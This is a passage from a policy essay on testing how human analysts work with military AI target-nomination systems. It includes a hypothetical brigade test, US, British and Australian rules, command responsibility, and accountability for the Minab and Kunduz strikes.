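Handing out a questionnaire after an exercise is much easier than doing any of this, but an operator who never noticed a bus beside the truck cannot report that she missed it. She may even rate her awareness highly, because nothing seemed to be missing. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a widely used survey in which people score their own awareness, has the same problem.

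People may also like a system for reasons that have little to do with how well they use it. It may be faster than the old one, or their commander may have fought to get it. Surveys are still worth doing, because operators can report confusing labels and tiring shifts that testers would not find in any log. Testers can then measure whether these problems cause errors.

### Ordinary crews, busy hours and free play

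According to Helmer and colleagues, operators consistently surprise designers by how they use equipment, or fail to use it, even when it contains no AI. Tests with the developer's staff or the unit's best analysts would miss most of these surprises, so test crews should include people of average ability who had the normal training and are on their normal shifts.

The workload should include realistic peaks that last long enough for a queue to build up, with at least one late in a shift. A ten-minute peak early in a shift mainly shows that operators can work quickly for a short time.

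In free play, the crew and an opposing team make their own decisions instead of following a script. The opposing team might cover a launcher with hay or drive it in a line of farm trucks, and the crew might switch off an alert that annoys them. Free play is harder to analyse than scripted runs because no two runs are the same, and a rare condition may never come up. A test programme also needs scripted runs so that every crew faces the conditions in which the system is known to be weak.

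### Devitt's interview probes

Logs can record that an analyst confirmed a label in six seconds, but not why. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, an established interview technique. The interviewer takes a person back through an incident step by step and asks what they noticed and considered at each decision.

Devitt's additional questions, or probes, cover whether the operator felt responsible, free to apply her own considerations, and capable of making the decision. For each feeling, the interviewer asks at which decision points the operator had it and at which she did not. If it stopped, the interviewer asks precisely when, and what affected it. The interviewer also asks how the operator worked out which person or system was responsible at each point. Devitt wants testers to use the probes alongside tests of situational awareness.

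Suppose an analyst reports that she felt responsible until a second detector gave the same label as the first, and then felt she was only passing the result along. The design team can then check the logs to see whether other analysts also stop enlarging the image once the second label appears. If they do, the display is probably discouraging them from checking.

Operators' answers are evidence of how they feel, which may differ from their actual situation. An analyst may feel free to refuse because she has never tried, or feel capable because nobody has told her about her mistakes. A soldier may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that he felt pressured by the officer who writes his performance reports.

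A stronger feeling of responsibility isn't always better either. Devitt describes a range from moral disengagement, in which people feel too little responsibility, to moral injury, in which they may feel too much. Moral injury is the psychological harm of feeling ethically compromised by what one did. She suspects that operators feel more responsible when they trust automation too little. A high score for felt responsibility could therefore come from an operator who is engaged, one who is distressed, or one who ignores good advice from the system.

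Devitt hopes the probes will help predict how reviewers assign responsibility after an incident, but she does not report testing them in her chapter. For now, they are most useful where they conflict with other evidence. For example, if an analyst felt free to stop a nomination, but the software forwarded it after four seconds, she did not understand how little control she had.

### An example: a target-nomination system

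Suppose a brigade wants to use a detector that nominates possible rocket launchers from drone video in a farming district. Three analysts review the nominations on each shift, and a proper check takes five minutes, so they can check 36 an hour. The staff expect 30 nominations in an ordinary hour and 50 in the busiest.

Twelve of the brigade's ordinary analysts take part in the test, in four crews. An opposing team drives launchers and farm trucks around a range as it likes, and the testers know which is which. Each crew works at both rates in daylight. Together, the crews review 400 nominations at each rate, 100 of launchers and 300 of trucks.

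| | 30 an hour | 50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers the crews confirmed | 92 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Trucks the crews confirmed | 6 of 300 | 27 of 300 |
| Trucks as a share of all confirmations | 6% | 23% |
| Correct answers when the simulation froze | 84% | 61% |
| Average workload rating (0–100) | 48 | 71 |

At the faster rate, nearly a quarter of the vehicles the crews confirmed were trucks. They rejected 91% of the trucks, which would look respectable in a summary, but there were three trucks for every launcher. That result rules out working at 50 an hour. One crew rated its workload at only 45 and called it manageable, but it had confirmed 11 of the 27 trucks, more than any other crew.

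The testers also need to know how the brigade would do without the detector. In a similar run, the crews searched the video themselves and confirmed 59 vehicles as launchers, but four of them (7%) were trucks. The share was about the same with the detector at the slower rate. The detector therefore helps the crews find many more launchers without making their confirmations less reliable on average, but it also leads them to mistake six trucks for launchers instead of four. A separate team with an infrared camera recognised five of those six as trucks. Six vehicles are too few to show how well this second check works, but it is clearly worth having.

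Other tests find problems that the brigade can fix. In the knowledge test, five of the 12 analysts think the date beside a building shows when someone last checked the record. It actually shows when the software last copied the record. The developers add the date of the last check, and all 12 analysts then read the screen correctly.

In the refusal exercise, a colonel presses each crew to confirm the identification of a blurred vehicle. Three crews withhold it and one gives in. An analyst from that crew says in her interview that she felt responsible throughout, but stopped feeling free to refuse when the colonel told the artillery to stand by. The brigade then bars anyone waiting to strike from speaking to the analysts during a check. When the testers repeat the exercise, all four crews withhold the identification, though they may have guessed its purpose.

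Dusk is a problem the brigade cannot fix in time. In a scripted run, the crews confirm 14 of 40 trucks carrying pipe. In another test, they predict whether the detector will be right on 20 dusk images, half of which it gets wrong. They average 11 correct predictions, compared with 16 in daylight. Someone who assumed the detector was always right would get 10.

The commander approves the system on these conditions:

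- The brigade uses it only between an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset.
- The software sends at most 30 nominations an hour and holds back those with the lowest scores. The commander accepts that the brigade will miss some launchers as a result.
- A second team identifies the vehicle with a different sensor before any strike.
- Independent reviewers slowly re-examine a random 40 of the analysts' confirmations each week, along with the second team's findings. The brigade stops using the system if six or more of the 40 are trucks.
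- The approval ends after 90 days, or earlier if an update changes what the detector flags.

The threshold of six is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases. If the true share of trucks stays at 6%, chance alone will produce six or more in about one week in 30, and the brigade will stop unnecessarily. If the share rises to 23%, the weekly sample will reach the threshold about nine times in ten. A larger sample would reduce both errors but would need more reviewers.

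### What an assessment can miss

The 90-day limit exists because an approval applies to a particular system, crew and place, all of which can change. Helmer and colleagues recommend repeating tests when the context changes, if necessary quickly and in the theatre of operations. Australia's control of weapons includes training and certification at acceptance and again before deployment, according to the stages listed in Devitt and Copeland's *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021). The second check could catch a crew that qualified on an older version of the system.

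An assessment in the first week would not reveal later changes in how crews behave, which can happen even if the software stays the same. The workplace scorecard that Devitt uses gives the example of an organisation that stops prioritising preventive safety measures after a six-month trial of an AI product without an incident.

Tests with human operators are also small. Developers can run software on huge numbers of cases, but Helmer and colleagues note that most systems will be tested with tens of people at best. If 20 operators take a test and none of them makes a particular dangerous mistake, as many as 14% of all operators might still make it. The brigade's test has the same problem, because only 12 people judged its 300 trucks. Simulated operators would help, but nobody can yet validate them.

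Armed forces may not have enough people to run even these tests. Soon after CDAO was set up, its testing chief, Jon Elliott, told DefenseScoop that test experts were always in high demand at the Pentagon. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had issued the AI testing manual five months earlier. His memo left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The services run most tests themselves, but the cut left fewer people to judge whether those tests were adequate, just as AI systems were becoming more common.

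Expertise in testing people together with AI is probably even scarcer. At the Seoul session, more audience members disagreed than agreed that human-centred testing includes measuring how people perform with AI systems. Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, but many of the others worked on policy, law or regulation, and people in those fields help decide what testers must do.

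The pressure to field systems quickly makes all these problems worse. In 2023 the Pentagon's operational test office identified the risk that the services would field AI systems before anyone could define and carry out adequate tests, according to slides hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association. Testing with human operators also tends to come late in development, when changes are difficult. A programme manager who learns at that stage that analysts misread the screen may be tempted to call the problem a training issue, as Patriot's developers did.

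The commander can decide before the test which results would stop deployment, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the scores. Someone outside the programme can also be given the power to withhold approval. In the British case study *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, independent examiners help monitor the system after it enters service, which would make it harder for a unit to let the conditions of its approval lapse.

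If rockets are hitting the brigade's base every evening, waiting three months for a better dusk detector could also get people killed. The commander might then reasonably let the detector direct drones at dusk, but require analysts to identify launchers from other evidence. If she goes further and accepts the detector's identifications despite the test results, she should record and sign her reasons, so that nobody can later blame the analysts for a risk she chose to take.

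## Who answers when operators were not properly prepared

When a commander signs her reasons for accepting a risk, an inquiry can easily find out who accepted it. The people who left an operator badly prepared seldom create such a clear record, and they may have made their mistakes years before the strike.

In June 2026 a US Defense Department official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official rightly added that it does not rest with the software. But an analyst's chain of command doesn't include the engineer who designed her screen or the tester who found a flaw in the detector, and it may not include whoever wrote her training course. Pentagon policy gives some of these people duties of their own.

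### What the Pentagon's directive requires

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomy in weapons within 90 days, by 3 September. No new text appears to have been public by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023.

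The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. With either kind, the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define that phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The specific duties are more useful to an inquiry:

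| Duty | Who carries it |
|---|---|
| Design interfaces that trained operators readily understand | The heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies |
| Certify that operators have had training, and review it periodically | The same officials |
| Set policy for training programmes | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness |
| Oversee standards for testing during development | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
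| Oversee standards for realistic operational tests, and judge whether major systems meet them | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Issue guidance on testing AI | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer |
| Use each weapon consistently with its testing and its operators' training | Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a specialised field |

For some autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve fielding. They must verify that the interface and training have been shown to let people exercise judgment, and that operators and commanders use the training to understand the system's limits.

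That senior review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to crew-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles. Patriot and Aegis in their usual roles would fall under the second exemption. The services still have to test exempt weapons and train their crews, and Pentagon test officials outside the services evaluate at least some of that testing, but the three senior officials don't have to verify the interface and training before fielding. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for other weapons. As written, the waiver removes only the review, so an inquiry could still ask a service why it skipped the training.

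The duty to certify operators is also weaker than it looks, because a service certifies that people have had training, not that they can catch the system's mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 could probably have met that requirement. The directive requires tests of later software changes but only periodic reviews of training, so a unit could receive a properly tested update months before anyone revises the course.

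The most important gap concerns decision-support systems, because the directive covers only weapon systems. A lawyer might argue that it covers part of Maven, since its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions software that cues targets to operators. But an analyst who reviews Maven's target nominations can't count on the directive's rules about interfaces and training, even though she may have more influence over who is killed than many people who operate weapons.

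CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to software that can select and engage targets without further intervention. This change would cover a future version of Maven that orders strikes itself. It might not cover the current version if a person approves every target, so decision-support systems seem to need a separate rule.

The Defense Department official also told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive doesn't require this, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that work without an operator in the loop. The error matters because people who believe an operator approved every shot will naturally blame the operator.

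Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to accountability and other concerns. The directive names no penalty for an official who certifies a badly trained crew. Outsiders also can't easily check whether officials did what it requires. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

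### The revision and the case for speed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update, blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the military's adoption of AI. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to test AI systems rigorously. Its section on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answer for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting Americans' civil liberties, but doesn't mention civilians abroad or badly prepared operators.

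The memorandum orders an AI curriculum within 120 days to teach staff what AI can and cannot do. That could help, but the experiments with cadets and the public give little reason to expect general knowledge of AI to prevent automation bias on its own.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update might speed up fielding, compress testing or reduce people's ability to exercise judgment. He feared both friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also raised the risk that an enemy could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts US bases, so that the country would expel US forces. Gallego asked about decision-support systems as well as weapons, and asked who was working on civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June, but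 had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

The case for moving faster is serious. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learns from each engagement. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated in six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried than Gallego about another revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

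The armed forces surely want reliable weapons, but the US Army wanted that for Patriot too, and still trained its crews badly. The argument for speed is much stronger for exercises than for combat. CSIS itself wants the military to build experience in training and exercises, and to systematically evaluate where the software fails. Operators would get more practice that way, and they would learn from early failures without anyone being killed.

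Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating. The memo also sets 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on career fields for robotics. A separate career field could keep operators in one job long enough to become good at it, which the Army's personnel system failed to do for Patriot operators.

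Congress may add duties of its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their target selection, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. Those reports would make it harder for an official to say after a fatal error that nobody could have known. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the systems work, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

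### British and Australian rules

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets out Joint Service Publication 936, which the ministry describes as the principal framework for adopting AI across the department, not just in weapons. *Principles into Practice*, a British resource on military ethics, explains that the policy requires suitably qualified and experienced staff who understand how their systems behave and what the limits are. A British analyst who reviews an AI system's nominations therefore has a better claim to proper training than her American counterpart has under Directive 3000.09. The requirement would still need a test of who is qualified, because without one a unit could call someone qualified after a half-day course.

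Australia goes further in naming people by requiring an Accountable Officer for each AI capability at each stage. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, argues that the policy still sets no operational standard for commanders. It describes an Australian who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's model, on the basis of intelligence work by people he has never met. He asks his lawyer whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, but doctrine does not make this clear.

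This is a problem for accountability as well as procedure. The partner may have tested the model and trained its own officers, while Australia certified its commander on something else. The article proposes that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising a strike. This would leave a record of what the commander knew, but it couldn't make up for training that neither country had given him.

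### Command responsibility

A superior is the obvious person to blame for a badly prepared operator. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be guilty because of crimes their subordinates commit. The Cove's article relies on this doctrine, citing Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war.

In international courts, a prosecutor has to prove roughly four things:

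1. A subordinate committed a crime, or was about to.
2. The superior had effective control over that subordinate.
3. The superior knew of the crime, or had reason to know.
4. The superior failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Courts disagree about what the third element requires. Article 86 covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was happening or about to happen. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Čelebići case in 2001 that this information could be quite general. A commander may have reason to know, for instance, if he has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or were drinking before a mission. But he isn't guilty merely because he failed to look for information. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter with military commanders because it also covers those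 who should have known in the circumstances. The United States belongs to neither treaty, although it accepts that commanders can be responsible in this way.

Suppose a brigade commander reads a report that her analysts have had no training on a detector that confuses pipe with launch tubes. She does nothing, and an analyst confirms a farm truck as a launcher. The report gave the commander ample warning of a mistake, but the doctrine of command responsibility covers crimes. War crimes generally require intent, or in some courts recklessness, and the analyst honestly believed the truck was a launcher. If the analyst committed no crime, the doctrine's first element, a crime by a subordinate, is missing. The detector's error doesn't meet that element either, because software can't commit a crime.

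Perversely, the worse the analyst's training, the more likely she is to be innocent, and the weaker the case against her commander under this doctrine. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure that their troops know their obligations under the law of war, but it doesn't require them to explain what a confidence score means.

Command responsibility would be easier to apply to a commander who knew that trained analysts were confirming every label without looking but let them continue. If the analysts' recklessness amounted to a crime, the commander could also be guilty for failing to stop it.

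In most other cases an inquiry should examine the commander's own conduct. Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Under US military law, service members commit dereliction of duty if they neglect a duty they knew about or reasonably should have known about. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that a subordinate committed a crime. If an order makes a colonel responsible for training analysts on a detector's weaknesses, and the colonel never arranges the training, the colonel may be guilty of this offence. It doesn't apply to civilian service secretaries, who usually face no real sanctions except political ones.

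Direct responsibility also helps with weapons that change course after approval. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm launched against a specific formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and it starts hunting them one by one. If it then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. An inquiry could instead ask whether she knew that the swarm would keep searching, and whether she could have ordered it to stop if the formation broke up. If nobody had told her how the swarm behaved, the inquiry should ask the same questions of the people who tested it and trained her.

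### Developers, integrators and testers

A developer builds a component such as a detector, and an integrator connects it to cameras, maps and databases. One company may do both. The developer should look for the conditions in which the detector fails and disclose them, because nobody else knows as much about its training data.

The integrator is responsible for errors in how the parts of a system connect. Suppose a database records when someone last checked a building, but the connection to the targeting screen passes on only the building's name and location. The analyst can't see that the record is ten years old, even though the database and the screen both work as designed. Testing either part alone would miss the problem, so the integrator has to look for it.

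Test officials should report their findings in terms a commander can use. They also need the authority to follow up on those findings, which the Army's independent evaluator lacked when Patriot's training fell short. It would be unfair to blame testers for ignored warnings if others were free to ignore them.

Victims of a wartime mistake have very little legal recourse in US courts against the companies involved. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat.

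For design defects more generally, the Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor can avoid liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition encourages disclosure, but a contractor that never looks for flaws can still meet it.

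The Pentagon can fill part of this gap through contracts that require a company to search for weaknesses, report them and supply new training material with each update. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon applies this properly, an official will have approved each important change. After an accident caused by an update, an inquiry could ask that official whether anyone told the operators about the change.

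### When the state answers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States belongs, a state that violates the rules of land warfare may have to pay compensation, even if nobody has identified a guilty soldier. A mistaken strike isn't automatically a violation, however, and lawyers disagree about how the law treats an honest and reasonable mistake.

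Poor preparation should make it harder for the state than for the operator to plead ignorance. An analyst can truthfully say that nobody told her a record was out of date, but the government can't say the same so easily if people in another of its offices knew. The duty to take feasible precautions arguably includes passing on such information, since sending it to the analyst would have taken very little effort.

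Enforcement is the weak point, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families without accepting legal liability. The families had waited more than seven years, and nobody had explained in court why the ship's large screens didn't show altitude.

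### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Much else about the strike is still uncertain.

Woodcock and Dorsey report that at least 157 adults and children died, including 120 schoolchildren. Newsweek gives about the same number of children in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

The explanation rests mainly on press reports. According to NOTUS, the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Newsweek says reports citing US officials blame ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite reports that personnel had known for years that the relevant records were old. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not check these accounts against the logs.

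Maven's role is in dispute. US forces were using it that day, but this doesn't show that it nominated the school. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right, Maven may have contributed by accurately displaying a bad record. It would then have worked as designed, much as Aegis did on the Vincennes.

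Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). His remarks don't establish what the human review involved, and the public doesn't know how many people looked at the target, what was on their screens or how long they had.

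Whether it would be fair to blame those reviewers depends on what they knew, what they could have changed and how free they were to decide. To establish what the reviewers knew, investigators would need to see the screens as they appeared that day. They would need to find out whether the screens showed when someone had last checked the record or only when the software had last copied it, and whether anyone had told the reviewers that such records often went unchecked. The reviewers have a weaker excuse if a recent image was one click away and nobody opened it than if they had no image at all.

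To judge how much control people had, the inquiry would need the time of each step and a list of who could have stopped the strike. Time pressure is a poor excuse for the organisation here, because a school building doesn't move. Planners may have wanted to hit many targets at once for surprise, but they chose how many to include. An individual reviewer with a long queue could still have a good excuse for a hurried check.

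A reviewer's freedom to object is harder to establish from logs. Investigators would have to ask what happened to people who had held up targets before. If the earlier warnings were ignored, a reviewer might have thought another one was pointless. That would help explain the reviewer's silence but would be a weaker excuse for it, at least if the reviewer had a specific doubt about this building.

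The same questions apply to the people who kept the records. If the reports are right, some of them had the knowledge that the reviewers lacked, but they might still have had too few staff to check the records and no authority to mark them as expired. In that case, whoever refused them the staff or the authority bears more responsibility. If a commander knew that the database had a backlog and allowed strikes based on it without a new review, I would expect an inquiry to start with that decision.

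On the reported facts, command responsibility would be hard to prove, because nobody has shown that a subordinate committed a crime. Dereliction of duty is more plausible if somebody was responsible for checking the record and neglected to do so. The case against the United States as a state looks stronger than the case against any individual, since it doesn't depend on finding one person who both received the warning and had the power to act on it.

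### Sanctions after Kunduz

The attack on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015 shows how the US military has handled a comparable failure that did not involve AI. An AC-130 gunship took off in a hurry, before its crew had been fully briefed and without the no-strike list on board, and some of its communications equipment failed in flight. The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. When their coordinates led them to an open field, they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. Headquarters had the no-strike list and received the building's coordinates shortly before the crew opened fire, but nobody there realized that the building was on the list.

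In April 2016 US Central Command announced action against 16 service members, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but concluded that this wasn't a war crime, because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Doctors Without Borders considered the penalties far too light.

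Central Command also blamed equipment failures, fatigue and the high pace of operations. It announced no sanction for anyone who had bought or maintained the equipment. It withheld the names of the 16, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had set the pace. An inquiry into Minab that followed this pattern might reprimand the last reviewers and their commanders, but not the people who left the record unchecked.

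### When many people share responsibility

The more people an inquiry considers, the easier it is for each to blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Each may have an excuse: the developer disclosed the flaw, the tester filed a report, the trainer had no time to cover it in the course, and the commander assumed that somebody had dealt with it. When a single operator is accountable, the victim's family at least has a named person to hold responsible.

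Kunduz is some evidence against the strongest version of this objection, since 16 people received sanctions for one attack. But the penalties were light, and a victim's family could reasonably wonder whether spreading the blame had made each person's share look small.

Assigning named people duties in advance is better than choosing one person to blame. Suppose that, before a brigade receives the detector that confuses pipe with launch tubes, a named tester must report its weaknesses, a named integrator must put a warning on the screen, a named officer must train the analysts, and the commander must sign for the remaining risk. If an analyst then confirms a farm truck as a launcher without having heard of the flaw, investigators can trace the warning from person to person and find where it stopped. Whoever failed to pass it on can't blame the others, because their duties were different.

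Naming accountable people works only if they have the power to act. An Accountable Officer who can't delay a deployment or pay for another week of training becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed like the operator for failures they had little power to prevent. Directive 3000.09 has nearly the opposite weakness. It assigns most duties to officials who have plenty of power but are too senior to know what an individual analyst learned. They have to delegate, and the directive doesn't require them to publish who they delegate to.

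Signing can become routine too, especially if each person assumes that the previous one checked properly. The officer who accepted a risk may have left by the time of the strike, so their successor needs a proper briefing and should be able to refuse the handover. Even then, some failures will fall outside everyone's assigned duties, as when a database and a screen each work but the date is lost in the transfer between them. Someone has to be responsible for the whole system, including the parts that nobody thought to assign.

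The most useful thing the Pentagon could publish about Minab is a history of the warnings that shows who gave them, who received the last one, and what that person had the authority to do.
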